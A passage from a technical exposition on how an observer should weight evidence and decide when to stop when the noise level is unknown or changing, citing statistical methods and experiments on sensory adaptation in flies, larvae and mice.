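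Many engineers prefer to avoid a prior. The generalised likelihood ratio, which Reinhard and Zoubir (2026), in *(Sequential) Joint Detection and Estimation*, describe as a natural and widely used extension of the ordinary ratio, uses the best-fitting value of the unknown parameter under each hypothesis. For rightward motion the best-fitting variance is the mean squared distance from +m, and for leftward motion the mean squared distance from −m. The ratio is

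[Σ(x + m)² / Σ(x − m)²]^(n/2),

which is the Bayesian formula with a and b set to zero. The five readings give 23 to 1.

With few readings this ratio can be badly misleading. If the observer stops when the ratio reaches 19, aiming for a 5% error rate, a first reading between 0.90 and 1.11 ends the test at once, because it is so close to +1 that the best-fitting variance for rightward motion is almost zero. With a true variance of 4, this happens on 4.2% of rightward trials and 2.5% of leftward ones, so 38% of decisions made after a single reading are wrong. The Bayesian observer in the example can't stop after one reading, since no single reading can push the odds beyond 7.2.

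Reinhard and Zoubir warn in general terms that the estimate adds uncertainty that the stopping rule ignores, so the test may stop too early and miss its error targets, especially with small samples. One remedy they mention is the bootstrap, which estimates the extra uncertainty by resampling the data. *Optimal Simultaneous Detection and Signal and Noise Power Estimation* (2014) points out that even with a fixed number of readings, the generalised ratio isn't the best choice for someone who has a prior.

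A shortcut is to calculate one sample variance and put it into the known-variance formula. *Dealing with Unknown Variances in Best-Arm Identification* (2022) considers both this and the generalised ratio for the related problem of finding which of several options has the highest mean. For the five readings, the usual sample variance is 2.3 and the shortcut gives 174 to 1. This is far too confident, because the shortcut ignores the possibility of leftward motion with a larger variance, which would make the readings much less extreme. With a weak signal and many readings, all these methods agree closely.

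### When the strength is unknown too

In a t-test, both the mean and the variance are unknown. Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance*, trace the sequential t-test back to Rushton's work in 1950. Rushton and others compared two values of the ratio of mean to standard deviation and looked for approximate thresholds that would control the error rate.

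The method discards the scale of the data. Multiplying every reading by ten changes the mean and the standard deviation but not their ratio, so a test of the ratio can use only the relative sizes of the readings. Wang and Ramdas compare this to people who collect leaves before units of length exist but can still record each leaf's size relative to the first. The probability of these relative sizes depends only on the ratio m/s. The two composite hypotheses therefore become simple ones, and the test can use an ordinary likelihood ratio again.

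This ratio equals the one obtained by averaging over all standard deviations with weight 1/s. In *E-Statistics, Group Invariance and Anytime Valid Testing*, Pérez-Ortiz, Lardy and colleagues (2022) proved that no valid measure of evidence grows faster in the worst case than the one that discards the scale. They add that no optimality results are known for the scale-free approach in Wald's setting, where the aim is to keep both kinds of error low with as few readings as possible. The sequential t-test therefore has no known counterpart to the Wald-Wolfowitz theorem.

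The next table shows how much the odds for the same five readings depend on what the observer assumes. The last row uses a flat prior for the mean and a prior proportional to 1/s for the standard deviation s, which leads to Student's t distribution.

| Assumption about signal and noise | Odds for rightward motion |
|---|---|
| m = 1, variance 4 | 20 to 1 |
| m = 1, variance averaged over the prior | 52 to 1 |
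| m = 1, best-fitting variance for each direction | 23 to 1 |
| m = 1, one sample variance for both directions | 174 to 1 |
| m/s = 1/2, neither m nor s known | 24 to 1 |
| Nothing known about m or s | 12 to 1 |

### Tests that remain valid whenever they stop

More recent anytime-valid tests give a stronger guarantee by limiting the chance of ever wrongly rejecting a hypothesis, whatever the true variance and whatever the reason for stopping. Such a test uses a quantity that starts at 1 and, if the hypothesis is true, has an average of at most 1 whenever the observer stops. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this quantity ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20.

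For the hypothesis that the mean is zero, one such quantity from Wang and Ramdas is

√(1/(n + 1)) · [(n + 1)V / ((n + 1)V − X²)]^(n/2),

where V is the sum of the squared readings. The five readings give only 1.3, a long way from 20. This test assumes nothing about the strength or direction of the signal, so it needs more evidence than the others.

A second construction repairs the flaw in the generalised likelihood ratio. It predicts each reading from a mean and variance estimated from earlier readings only, and compares the result with the best fit that the hypothesis allows. A reading that happens to be close to +m can then no longer produce its own tiny variance estimate. Wang and Ramdas also give a version for the hypothesis that the mean is zero or below. An observer could run this test in both directions and, when one direction is rejected, name the other. The chance of a wrong answer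 would be at most 5%, whatever the signal strength and noise level. The test does not guarantee a quick answer, and with no signal it may never give one.

Wang and Ramdas tried their tests on weight changes in young women being treated for anorexia, adding one patient at a time. For one treatment, a test of the first kind rejected the hypothesis of no effect after 15 of the 17 patients. For another, an ordinary t-test on all 29 patients gave a p-value of 0.035, but neither kind of sequential test rejected the hypothesis.

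They also show that some loss of speed is unavoidable when the variance is unknown. If the true mean is μ, the logarithm of the evidence against a zero mean can grow by at most ½ ln(1 + μ²/s²) per reading, compared with μ²/(2s²) when the variance is known. The loss is the same as in the Bayesian test above, where the two means are 2m apart. If μ is half the standard deviation, the evidence takes roughly 27 readings to reach 20 instead of 24, not counting any extra readings needed because μ is also unknown. The loss is greater when few readings must give high certainty. With a known variance, lowering the permitted error a hundredfold, from 5% to 0.05%, widens a confidence interval by a factor of about 1.8. With five readings and an unknown variance, the best achievable rate implies a factor of about 2.5.

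### Wanting the signal-to-noise ratio as well

All these methods treat the noise level as a nuisance. In some applications the user also wants to know the noise level or the signal-to-noise ratio. A radio receiver, for example, can use that ratio to choose its settings. Fauß, Nagananda and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential joint signal detection and signal-to-noise ratio estimation*, looked for the test that achieves given error rates and a given precision for the ratio with the fewest samples. They simplified the problem by turning the signal and noise readings into a single series of yes-or-no outcomes.

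Reinhard, Fauß and Zoubir (2019), in *Bayesian Sequential Joint Signal Detection and Signal-to-Noise Ratio Estimation*, give the signal and noise variances known priors instead. Their signal fluctuates around zero, so it only adds variance, and one stream of data isn't enough to separate it from the noise. They therefore assume a second sensor, shielded from the signal, that records noise alone. The dot-motion observer doesn't need one, because in that task the signal shifts the mean and the noise produces the scatter.

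In Reinhard and Zoubir's example, both error rates had to stay below 5% and the mean squared error of the estimated ratio below about 1.25. The best test took 23.8 samples on average. An SPRT that averaged over the priors, followed by an estimate from the samples it had collected, took only 9.9 and made fewer errors than allowed, but its mean squared error was 5.69. They explain that the two aims conflict because error probabilities fall exponentially with the number of samples, while the squared error of an estimate falls only in inverse proportion to it. An observer who only wants the direction should therefore stop long before the signal-to-noise ratio is well known.

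### How fast the variance can be learned

The noise variance on its own is easier to learn than the ratio. For a Gaussian reading with mean zero and variance v, the average of x² is v and the average of x⁴ is 3v². The variance of x² is therefore 3v² − v² = 2v², and its standard deviation is √2 times its mean. Averaging n independent readings reduces this by √n, so the relative error of the estimated variance is

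√(2/n).

Radio astronomers depend on this rule because they measure faint sources as small changes in noise power. NRAO's *Essential Radio Astronomy* derives it in the same way and calls it the heart of the radiometer equation, which gives the sensitivity of a radio telescope.

An observer who gets an independent sample every 10 milliseconds collects 20 samples in 200 milliseconds, which gives the variance estimate a relative error of 32%. With a sample every 40 milliseconds, the observer collects only five, and the relative error is 63%. The distribution of the estimate is also lopsided. With 20 samples, the estimate lies between 0.54 and 1.57 times the true variance 90% of the time. With five, the range is 0.23 to 2.2. The lower end of that range is close to a fourfold underestimate, which, as shown earlier, gives the test an error rate of 32% instead of 5%.

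Samples can also come from several detectors at once. If ten detectors have the same noise level and fluctuate independently, five samples from each give 50 in total, which reduces the error from 63% to 20%. The reduction is smaller if the fluctuations are correlated, and if they are identical, the extra detectors don't reduce the error at all.

Unlike the relative error in the signal strength, the relative error in the variance doesn't depend on how noisy the display is or how strong the signal is. The relative error in the signal strength is 1/√(kt). At k = 3 per second, it is 129% after 200 milliseconds, about four times the error in the variance with samples every 10 milliseconds.

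The observer doesn't need to know the direction either. The mean squared reading exceeds the variance by m², which at k = 3 per second is 3% of the variance for 10-millisecond readings and 12% for 40-millisecond ones. Subtracting the known m² removes this excess whichever way the dots move. An observer who doesn't know m can measure the scatter around the sample mean instead, which is as precise as knowing m but having one fewer sample.

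### Why an ideal Wiener process reveals its variance at once

The √(2/n) rule doesn't specify the interval between samples. In the drift-diffusion model that interval can be arbitrarily short, because the noise is a Wiener process, whose increments are independent at every scale. An observer could divide one millisecond into a thousand steps and estimate the variance to within 4.5%, or into a million steps and estimate it to within 0.14%. As the number of steps goes to infinity, the sum of the squared increments over any time T, however short, converges to exactly s²T.

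Mathematicians call this sum the quadratic variation. It depends "entirely" on the size of the noise, as *Weak-Form Recovery of Stochastic Generators* (2026) puts it. The drift contributes only m²δ² to each squared increment over a step δ, for a total of m²Tδ, which vanishes as the steps shrink. *Noise-Aware System Identification for High-Dimensional Stochastic Dynamics* (2024) uses this to estimate the noise first, without knowing the drift. As shown earlier, finer steps don't help estimate the drift.

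Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget (2014), in *Optimal decision-making with time-varying evidence reliability*, take the same view of perceptual decisions. In their model, the observer can estimate the reliability instantly and exactly, even though it fluctuates during the trial. Under this assumption, if the noise is constant, the test described at the start of this discussion becomes Wald's SPRT from the first instant. The loss from not knowing the variance also disappears, because ½ ln(1 + 4kδ)/δ approaches 2k as δ shrinks.

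### Correlation time

Readings of a real signal are correlated when they are taken close together in time. A photoreceptor or a neuron takes time to respond, so two readings a tenth of a millisecond apart are nearly identical. The correlation time τ measures how long this correlation lasts.

Suppose the correlation of the noise fades exponentially with time constant τ. Over long periods, the accumulated noise still has variance s² per unit time, but its increment over a short step δ has variance

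s² [δ − τ(1 − exp(−δ/τ))].

For steps much shorter than τ, this is close to s²δ²/(2τ), which shrinks much faster than δ. An observer who divides the squared increments by δ, as for a Wiener process, therefore underestimates the variance. With τ = 10 milliseconds, steps of 1 millisecond give 5% of the true variance, steps of 10 milliseconds 37%, and steps of 100 milliseconds 90%. Very fine steps would make the stream look almost free of noise, and the observer would decide far too soon.

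This smoothness is visible in the signal's correlation function, which has a sharp peak at zero lag when white noise drives the signal and a rounded one when correlated noise does (*Colored-LIM*, 2024). Correlated noise also affects estimates of drift. *Filtered data based estimators for stochastic processes driven by colored noise* (2023) shows that raw data from a process with correlated noise don't yield the drift coefficient of its white-noise limit, but that filtered data do.

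The usual remedy for the variance is to use only widely spaced readings. *Parameter Estimation for Multiscale Diffusions* finds that the best spacing lies between the fast and slow time scales of the process. *Diffusion Parameter Estimation for the Homogenized Equation* (2018) proposes measuring from one local peak or trough to the next instead of at fixed intervals. Both approaches need data that cover enough time. The fast time scale is usually unknown, as *Data-driven subsampling rates for diffusion parameter estimation of SDEs* (2026) notes, so the right spacing has to be inferred from the same data.

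In theory, an observer could learn the variance of correlated noise instantly from ever finer details of the signal, if they knew the exact shape of the correlations and could read the signal with unlimited precision. In practice, the sensor's own noise hides those details, and nobody knows the shape of the correlations that exactly.

A practical observer can average the squared fluctuations of the momentary signal. If the correlation fades exponentially and T is much longer than τ, this average is as precise as one from T/τ independent samples, so its relative error is about

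√(2τ/T).

We can therefore treat the intervals of 10 and 40 milliseconds in the earlier example as correlation times. Sampling the signal more than once per correlation time barely improves the estimate. To reduce the relative error to 25%, the observer needs the equivalent of 32 independent samples, which takes 320 milliseconds if τ is 10 milliseconds and about 1.3 seconds if τ is 40 milliseconds.

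## How far back should the estimate reach when the noise level keeps changing?

An observer estimating a constant noise level should use every reading since the start, because each one reduces the sampling error and none goes out of date. If the noise level changes, old readings come from conditions that no longer hold, so the estimate should use only readings within a limited memory window. The best window is long enough that a few unusually large or small readings don't throw the estimate off, but short enough that the estimate doesn't lag far behind the true noise level.

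Sensory adaptation, in which sensory cells adjust their responses to recent signals, involves the same trade-off. Conti and Mora (2022), in *Nonequilibrium dynamics of adaptation in sensory systems*, treat adaptation as a way to infer the current mean or variance of a signal from its past. The cell has to use enough of the past to estimate these well, but not so much that the estimate is out of date.

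### The best window for noise that drifts

A simple way to follow a changing noise level is to keep a running average of the squared readings in which older readings count for less. A reading that is u seconds old gets a weight proportional to exp(−u/T), where T is the length of the memory window, so a reading T seconds old counts 37% as much as the newest one. Suppose also that independent samples arrive every D seconds, where D is roughly the correlation time of the noise, and that the signal is weak enough that the squared readings reflect almost only the noise.

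It is convenient to work with ln s², because a small error in ln s² equals the relative error in s². By the √(2/n) rule, a single sample measures ln s² with a variance of 2. (This applies to an average of the squares. Averaging the logarithms of the squares would be worse, with a variance of 4.9 per sample, because a reading that happens to fall near zero has a huge negative logarithm.)

The estimate has two sources of error. The running average reduces sampling error as much as an ordinary average of 2T/D samples would, so the variance of the sampling error is 2 divided by 2T/D, or

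D/T.

The other error comes from lag. Suppose ln s² wanders at random and gains variance Q per second. When a change happened u seconds ago, the readings from before it still have a share exp(−u/T) of the total weight, so the estimate misses that share of the change. Squaring this share, multiplying by Q and adding up over the whole past gives a variance of

QT/2.

A longer window reduces the sampling error and increases the lag error. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

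T = √(2D/Q),

where the total error variance is √(2DQ). The Kalman filter, the standard optimal method for following a randomly drifting quantity, settles on the same window after it has run for a while. The calculation treats the errors as small and roughly Gaussian, so it is only approximate when the window holds just a few samples.

As an illustration, suppose independent samples arrive every 20 milliseconds and Q is 1 per second, so that the noise variance typically changes by a factor of 2.7 in a second. The best window is then 200 milliseconds. The remaining error in ln s² has a standard deviation of 0.45, so the estimated variance is typically wrong by a factor of 1.56. If samples instead arrive every 50 milliseconds and Q is 0.25 per second, the best window is about 630 milliseconds and the standard deviation of the error is 0.40.

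An error of this size is tolerable. In the earlier reward example, overestimating or underestimating the variance by a factor of 1.56 for a whole trial reduces the net reward from 0.84 to about 0.81.

The table gives the best window for several combinations, with the remaining error in ln s² in brackets.

| Time between independent samples | Q = 0.01 per second | Q = 0.25 per second | Q = 1 per second |
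|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1.4 s (0.12) | 0.28 s (0.27) | 0.14 s (0.38) |
| 20 ms | 2.0 s (0.14) | 0.40 s (0.32) | 0.20 s (0.45) |
| 50 ms | 3.2 s (0.18) | 0.63 s (0.40) | 0.32 s (0.56) |

The best window length depends on how fast the environment changes and on the correlation time of the readings, but not on how noisy the display is. The best window is also shorter with several detectors. With ten detectors whose noise is independent, it is about a third as long as with one, and the estimate is more accurate.

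Because of the square root, the noise has to drift a hundred times faster to justify a window a tenth as long. Using a window twice or half the best length raises the error variance by only 25% and the typical error by 12%. Conti and Mora found the same 25% increase for an observer tracking a drifting mean, when the signal is fairly clear and wrong assumptions about the environment double the window.

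The observer still needs some idea of Q. Conti and Mora point out that an observer who ignores the possibility of change will keep counting every past reading. An observer could learn the pace of change from experience, which they call meta-adaptation, but this must be slower than the adaptation itself because it requires seeing many changes.

### Restarting after a jump

The formula assumes that the noise level drifts continuously. If it instead stays constant for a while and then jumps, a fixed window is a poor compromise, because the observer would do better with a longer window between jumps and a much shorter one just after a jump.

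Laboratory tasks often produce a jump at a known moment. If the computer draws a new noise level for each trial, readings from the previous trial tell the viewer nothing about the current level, beyond the range of levels to expect. The viewer should discard them when the trial begins and let the window grow from zero. If the level also drifts during the trial, the Kalman filter gives the best window at a time t after the start as

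T tanh(t/T),

with T = √(2D/Q) as before. At first this is almost equal to t, so every reading since the start of the trial counts equally. Later it levels off at T. The error variance is √(2DQ)/tanh(t/T), which starts very high and falls to the earlier value. The table shows both for D = 20 milliseconds and Q = 1 per second.

| Time since the trial began | Best window | Error in ln s² |
|---|---|---|
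| 100 ms | 92 ms | 0.66 |
| 200 ms | 152 ms | 0.51 |
| 400 ms | 193 ms | 0.46 |
| Much longer | 200 ms | 0.45 |

These figures are for a viewer who starts with no idea of the noise level. Knowing that it usually lies within a factor of two of some typical value is as informative as about four samples, or 80 milliseconds of viewing. If the noise level stays the same for a whole block of trials, the viewer shouldn't restart the estimate on each trial, because the earlier trials provide far more samples than a single trial can.

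A jump in the middle of a trial is harder to deal with, because the observer has to work out that it has happened. Młynarski and Hermundstad, in *Adaptive coding for dynamic sensory inference*, model an ideal observer in an environment that switches between a low and a high variance, with a 1% chance of a switch at each reading. The observer keeps a single number, the probability p that the variance is low. Before each new reading, this probability becomes

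p(1 − h) + (1 − p)h,

where h is the chance of a switch, and Bayes' rule then updates it with the reading itself. The first step prevents the observer from ever becoming completely certain, so new readings can always change the belief.

This observer has no fixed window. A reading changes the belief a lot if the observer is uncertain or the reading is surprising, and very little if the observer is confident and the reading is ordinary. Old readings therefore lose their influence quickly after the noise level jumps and keep it while conditions are stable.

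The difference between drift and jumps also affects how adaptation time should depend on the environment. Conti and Mora derived this for a changing mean. Let τ be the time scale on which the mean changes and θ the time an observer needs to distinguish its typical values from the noise. If the mean drifts and θ is much shorter than τ, the best adaptation time is approximately

ln 2 · √(τθ/2).

This has the same form as the window for a drifting variance, with a sampling time and an environmental time multiplied under a square root. If the mean instead jumps between two known values, the adaptation time is, to a first approximation,

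(θ/4) ln²(τ/θ).

When τ/θ rises from 100 to 10,000 because changes become rarer, the adaptation time grows tenfold under the first formula and only fourfold under the second. Other patterns of change are expected to fall between the two.

For a variance that jumps between two values, Conti and Mora had to use simulations with discrete readings, because an observer of ideal white noise would learn the variance instantly. The adaptation time again grew more slowly than the time between switches. The two were roughly proportional only when switches came almost as often as independent samples, and then the observer adapted poorly.

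They also tested an observer who assumes the mean drifts steadily when it actually jumps. Over a wide range of conditions, this observer reacts to jumps faster than the ideal one because it always expects change. But it never becomes as confident as it should between jumps, so its estimate is less accurate overall.

### Rises are easier to detect than falls

An observer can detect a rise in variance sooner than a fall of the same size. DeWeese and Zador proved this for the best possible estimate in a broad class of changing environments (*Asymmetric Dynamics in Optimal Variance Adaptation*, 1998). If the variance is fixed, however, an ideal observer adapts to a rise in the mean as fast as to a fall.

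The reason is that one large reading is strong evidence of high variance, while one small reading is only weak evidence of low variance. Suppose the variance is either 1 or 4. The LLR of a reading x in favour of the higher variance is

0.375x² − 0.69.

A reading of 4 gives an LLR of 5.3, or odds of about 200 to 1 for the higher variance. Readings at least this large occur about 5% of the time if the variance is 4 and about once in 16,000 readings if it is 1. Small readings are common at both noise levels, so a single reading can give odds of at most 2 to 1 for the lower variance, and only when it is exactly zero.

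The evidence for the new level grows on average by 0.81 per reading if the variance has risen to 4, but by only 0.32 if it has fallen to 1. An observer who starts out 99% sure of the old level therefore needs roughly 6 readings to reach even odds after a rise and 14 after a fall, or about 0.1 and 0.3 seconds with independent samples every 20 milliseconds.

The difference is greater for larger changes. The evidence grows 4.4 times as fast after a rise as after a fall when the variance changes ninefold, but only 1.3 times as fast when it changes by 50%.

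The simple running average has the same asymmetry. If the true variance jumps from 1 to 4, the average comes within a factor of two of the new value when it reaches 2, a third of the way up, which takes 0.41T. If the variance drops from 4 to 1, the average has to cover two thirds of the gap to get equally close, which takes 1.10T. With a window of 200 milliseconds, these times are about 80 and 220 milliseconds.

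A decision-maker therefore underestimates the noise only briefly after it rises, giving new readings too much weight, but overestimates it for longer after it falls, remaining too cautious. Conti and Mora note that detecting rises quickly makes the estimate less steady when the variance is high. Small readings are frequent even then, and they repeatedly look like signs of a fall, whereas few readings are misleading when the variance is low.

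An observer who watches only for surprising readings would miss a fall in variance, because the readings then lie closer to the mean than expected and each is less surprising than usual. Młynarski and Hermundstad therefore compare the surprise of each reading with the average surprise the observer expects, and treat a difference in either direction as a sign of change.

### A motion-sensitive neuron in the fly

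Neuroscientists have measured how fast sensory systems adapt to a change in variance. In *Multiple timescales of adaptation in a neural code*, Fairhall, Lewen and colleagues recorded from H1, a neuron in the blowfly's visual system that responds to horizontal motion. The immobilised fly faced a screen showing a random pattern of dark and light vertical bars, which moved at a velocity that changed at random every 2 milliseconds. The standard deviation of the velocity alternated between two values, one five times the other, so the variance changed 25-fold. A full cycle lasted between 4 and 40 seconds.

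After a rise in variance, H1's firing rate jumped and then declined slowly, over a time proportional to the cycle length. Fairhall and colleagues argued that an efficient system should adapt much faster than this seconds-long decline suggests. H1's spikes depend on motion within a window of about 100 milliseconds, so a few seconds provide several tens of independent samples, enough to estimate the variance to within about 20%. The actual changes in variance were far larger than that.

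They therefore looked at how strongly a given velocity affected the neuron's chance of firing. In steady conditions, H1 responds to velocity relative to the velocity's recent standard deviation, so the same movement produces a weaker response when the velocity fluctuates widely. After the variance switched, the amplitude of this response matched the new variance within 200 milliseconds, and its detailed time course settled within a second. The response to older motion, which matters more when the variance is low, took longest to settle.

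Fairhall and colleagues also measured how much information each spike carried about the velocity. After a rise in variance, the information per spike recovered in about 100 milliseconds. After a fall, they could not detect any loss. This matches Conti and Mora's prediction that a neuron still adjusted to the old variance loses more information after a rise than after a fall, even though it adapts faster to the rise.

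Recognising which of two very different noise levels applies takes much less data than measuring an unfamiliar one, so the figure of 200 milliseconds doesn't show that H1 can measure an unfamiliar level in that time. At the estimated rate of one independent sample every 100 milliseconds, the neuron would have had only two samples, for which the √(2/n) rule gives a relative error of 100%. With a 25-fold difference in variance between two levels, however, a single sample provides an average LLR of 10.4 after a rise and 1.1 after a fall. The neuron also rescaled its response when the standard deviation varied randomly over about 3 seconds, without two fixed levels, but the researchers analysed that response in 2-second blocks, which are too coarse to show a delay of a few hundred milliseconds.

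### Does adaptation slow down in a stable environment?

If the brain's memory window is well chosen, it should be longer when the noise level changes less often. The slow decline of H1's firing rate does lengthen in this way, but too much. It took about ten times as long when the cycle lasted ten times as long, whereas with drifting noise, the best window is only 3.2 times as long when the drift is ten times slower.

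In 2009, Wark, Fairhall and Rieke reported a similar proportional relationship in the retina. According to Conti and Mora, the theory that accompanied these measurements also gave a proportional relationship, but it assumed an observer who considers a switch almost impossible. Such an observer never reaches a steady state, so the result depends on the starting conditions and on how long the simulation runs. Conti and Mora add that neither the fly experiments nor the retinal ones tested the proportional relationship against alternatives, such as a square root. If the relationship is proportional, they suggest, these sensory systems are not optimal for simple laboratory stimuli, perhaps because the systems evolved to handle more complex ones under limits on energy and cell chemistry.

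Another explanation is that the firing rate and the variance estimate follow different time courses. In H1, the sensitivity to velocity adjusted much faster than the firing rate. Fairhall and colleagues concluded that the slow change in firing rate provides separate information about the variance rather than showing how far the neuron has adapted, so the neuron's output still indicates how widely the velocity is fluctuating. The proportional relationship in firing rates may therefore not apply to the memory window.

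### Fruit-fly larvae

In *Variance adaptation in navigational decision making*, Gepner, Wolk and colleagues (2018) studied the behaviour of fruit-fly larvae, which crawl in fairly straight runs and occasionally stop to turn in a new direction. They exposed the larvae to blue light whose brightness changed at random, and every 20 seconds they raised or lowered the variance of these changes by a factor of nine. In other experiments, they simulated a fluctuating odour by using red light to activate genetically modified smell neurons.

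They then estimated how strongly a change in the light or odour affected the chance of a turn. The larvae were more sensitive when the variance was low. Their sensitivity dropped suddenly after the variance rose and recovered gradually after it fell. To check that their analysis hadn't created this asymmetry, the researchers simulated larvae that adapted instantly. When they analysed the simulated data in the same way, sensitivity changed suddenly after both rises and falls in variance.

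Next they fitted an ideal observer who assumes that the variance drifts, as in the window formula above. For the light, the best fit had the larva taking a new reading every 0.85 seconds and expecting the variance to change over about 6 seconds. For the odour, the figures were 0.7 and 11 seconds. If we take the 6 and 11 seconds as 1/Q, the formula gives memory windows of 3 to 4 seconds, at least 16 times as long as H1's response amplitude took to adjust. This conversion is rough, but it illustrates how widely adaptation times can differ between systems that both behave much like good estimators.

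The larvae kept separate estimates for the two senses. When Gepner and colleagues presented light and odour together and switched the variance of only one, the larvae changed their sensitivity only to that one.

### Mice listening for a sound in noise

Angeloni, Młynarski and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of cortical contrast adaptation predict perception of signals in noise*, measured adaptation in neurons and behaviour. They played mice a rapid series of random chords. After three seconds, the contrast (how much the loudness varied) switched from low to high or high to low. At some point after the switch, a target sound might play, and the mouse could earn water by licking when it heard the target.

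In a mouse that had not learned the task, 45 of the 97 neurons recorded in the auditory cortex became less sensitive at high contrast. Their sensitivity adjusted with a median time constant of 48 milliseconds after a rise in contrast and 290 milliseconds after a fall. Trained mice's ability to detect a faint target changed in the same direction, with median time constants of 23 milliseconds after a rise and 130 milliseconds after a fall.

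The figure for falls in contrast is the more informative measure of behaviour. When contrast rises, the background starts to mask the target immediately, so detection would get worse even in a mouse that didn't adapt. When contrast falls, detection becomes easier at once, and further gradual improvement suggests that the mouse's hearing is still adjusting.

Other results link the auditory cortex to performance. When Angeloni and colleagues silenced it with a drug, mice became much worse at detecting the target in noise but not in silence. The sensitivity of the cortical neurons also predicted how well the mice did from one session to the next. However, the neurons adapted only partially. The median change in sensitivity across all 97 was a tenth of what would fully compensate for the contrast.

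### Why adaptation doesn't show that decisions use the noise estimate

These experiments show that nervous systems can respond to a change in variance within a few hundred milliseconds, at least when the change is large. They do not show that a decision-maker uses an estimate of the noise to weight evidence, because neurons have another reason to adapt, which is their limited range of firing rates. A blowfly rotates at about 50 degrees per second in straight flight and about 2,000 during acrobatics, and H1 could not represent both well with the same sensitivity.

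This type of adaptation also weights readings differently from the SPRT. H1 divides its input by approximately the standard deviation s, and the larvae do much the same, with an allowance for internal noise. The SPRT divides each reading by the variance s². If the noise variance quadruples during a trial, adaptation halves the weight of each new reading, but the correct weight is a quarter of the old one. A later stage of the brain would have to divide by s again to correct this.

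Even so, a decision-maker that simply adds up the output of adapted neurons would do quite well. Suppose the noise variance is 1 in the first half of a trial and 4 in the second, while the signal stays the same. At the end of the trial, the sum of the raw readings has 64% of the signal-to-noise ratio of the best weighted sum. If the sensory neurons have already divided each reading by s, the sum of the divided readings has 90%. A viewer could therefore give noisy moments less influence even if the part of the brain that makes the decision has no estimate of the noise.

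The behavioural results leave the same question open. The larvae decided when to turn, and the mice decided whether a brief sound had occurred. Neither experiment measured how an animal adds up evidence over time for one answer against another, or whether it changes the amount of evidence it requires when the noise level changes.

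## When should a decision-maker stop if reliability changes during the decision?

If the noise level changes during a trial, the observer has to adjust both how much weight to give each reading and how certain to be before stopping. Drugowitsch gives the example of a tennis player judging where the opponent's shot will land. The player learns little when the ball has just left the racket and more once it has passed the net. How sure the player should be before moving depends on how informative the view is now and how informative it is likely to become.

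In 2014, Drugowitsch and colleagues calculated the best stopping policy for an observer who knows the reliability at every instant but can't predict exactly how it will change.

### A reliability that wanders around a mean

Their model fixes the signal strength m at 1 and lets only the noise vary. The reliability 1/s² is then equal to the signal-to-noise ratio k, and the evidence stream is

dX = z dt + dW/√k.

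The reliability itself follows

dk = η(k̄ − k) dt + σ √(2ηk/k̄) dB,

where B is a second Wiener process, independent of W. The first term pulls k back towards its long-run mean k̄. The second pushes it up and down at random, with smaller pushes as k gets close to zero. In the long run, k has a gamma distribution with mean k̄ and standard deviation σ, and each trial starts with a random draw from this distribution. The speed η determines how long a good or bad spell lasts. If η is 2 per second, a deviation from the mean shrinks on average to 37% of its size in half a second.

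Cox, Ingersoll and Ross introduced this process in 1985 to describe interest rates. Drugowitsch and colleagues told a reviewer that they chose it because it keeps the reliability positive, has only three parameters with clear meanings, and can produce a wide range of patterns, including changes that look almost like jumps. The observer knows all three parameters.

The examples usually use k̄ = 0.4 per second and σ = 0.2. For the monkey whose k was about 3 per second at 12.8% coherence, a k of 0.4 would correspond to roughly 5% coherence, which is a hard trial. A correct choice earns a reward of 1, an error earns nothing, and each second subtracts c = 0.1.

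### Reliability-weighted belief

A reading x that arrives when the reliability is k has an LLR of 2kx. Adding these up over the trial gives

L = 2 ∫ k dX,

and the belief that the dots move right is

g = 1/(1 + exp(−L)).

This is the same logistic function as in Wald's problem, except that each reading now has its own weight. The observer weights a reading once, when it arrives, and can then forget both the reading and its reliability, because nothing that happens later changes the weight. When the variance was constant but unknown, the observer had to keep revising the weight of all the earlier readings.

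### The bound depends on the current reliability

The best policy again follows from Bellman's equation, but the value V now depends on the belief and the current reliability:

V(g, k) = max{ g, 1 − g, E[V(g′, k′)] − c δt }.

Looking for a further δt may now change both the belief and the reliability. Elapsed time doesn't appear in the equation because this observer already knows how difficult the trial is. When the signal strength was unknown, the observer used elapsed time as a clue to the difficulty.

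Drugowitsch and colleagues solved the equation on a grid of 200 levels of belief and 200 levels of reliability. They started from a guess for V, calculated the right-hand side, and repeated this with each result as the next guess until the values stopped changing. To find the expected value of looking further, they modelled V as spreading over the grid according to a partial differential equation, which was much faster than adding up every possible transition.

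The decision-maker should stop when belief reaches either of two bounds, which are symmetric about one half and move whenever the reliability k changes. Past values of k don't affect the bounds, because the belief already reflects how heavily earlier readings were weighted, and the future course of k depends only on its present value.

The bound rises with the current reliability, for the same reason as with constant noise. If k is low and likely to stay low, another second of sampling carries the same penalty as when k is high but provides less information.

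So a change in reliability can trigger a decision by itself. Suppose the reliability changes very slowly and c is 0.1. The best bound is then 83% when k is 0.4 and 72% when k is 0.2. An observer who is 80% sure should keep looking while k is 0.4 but choose immediately if it falls to 0.2, even without new evidence about the direction.

### Higher bounds and faster decisions

Drugowitsch and colleagues point out that an observer with a higher bound decides sooner, even though the belief has further to move, because reliable evidence moves it to a high bound faster than unreliable evidence moves it to a low one.

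The earlier formulas for the best bound and the mean decision time at constant reliability show when this is true. The table applies them with c = 0.1 and gives the bound as a level of belief.

| Reliability k (per second) | Best bound on belief | Mean decision time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 72% | 1.01 |
| 0.4 | 83% | 1.34 |
| 1 | 94% | 1.17 |
| 2 | 97% | 0.82 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.52 |

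At high reliability, doubling k doubles the speed at which the log odds grow but raises the bound by only about ln 2, or 0.7, so decisions get faster. At low reliability, the bound falls so steeply that the observer gives up early, and decisions get faster as the evidence gets worse. Decisions are slowest when k is about 5c, which is 0.5 here. Better evidence therefore brings faster decisions only above that point, and the mean reliability of 0.4 in most of the examples is slightly below it. The exact turning point will be different when reliability fluctuates, but the observer will have the same reason to give up early.

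### The effect of the speed of change

When reliability changes slowly, its current value is a good guide to the rest of the trial, so the bound depends strongly on k. For very slow change, the bound is the one in the table. When reliability changes quickly, its current value barely helps predict even the near future. An observer in a bad spell can wait a moment for a better one, and a good spell may soon end, so the bound is almost the same for every k.

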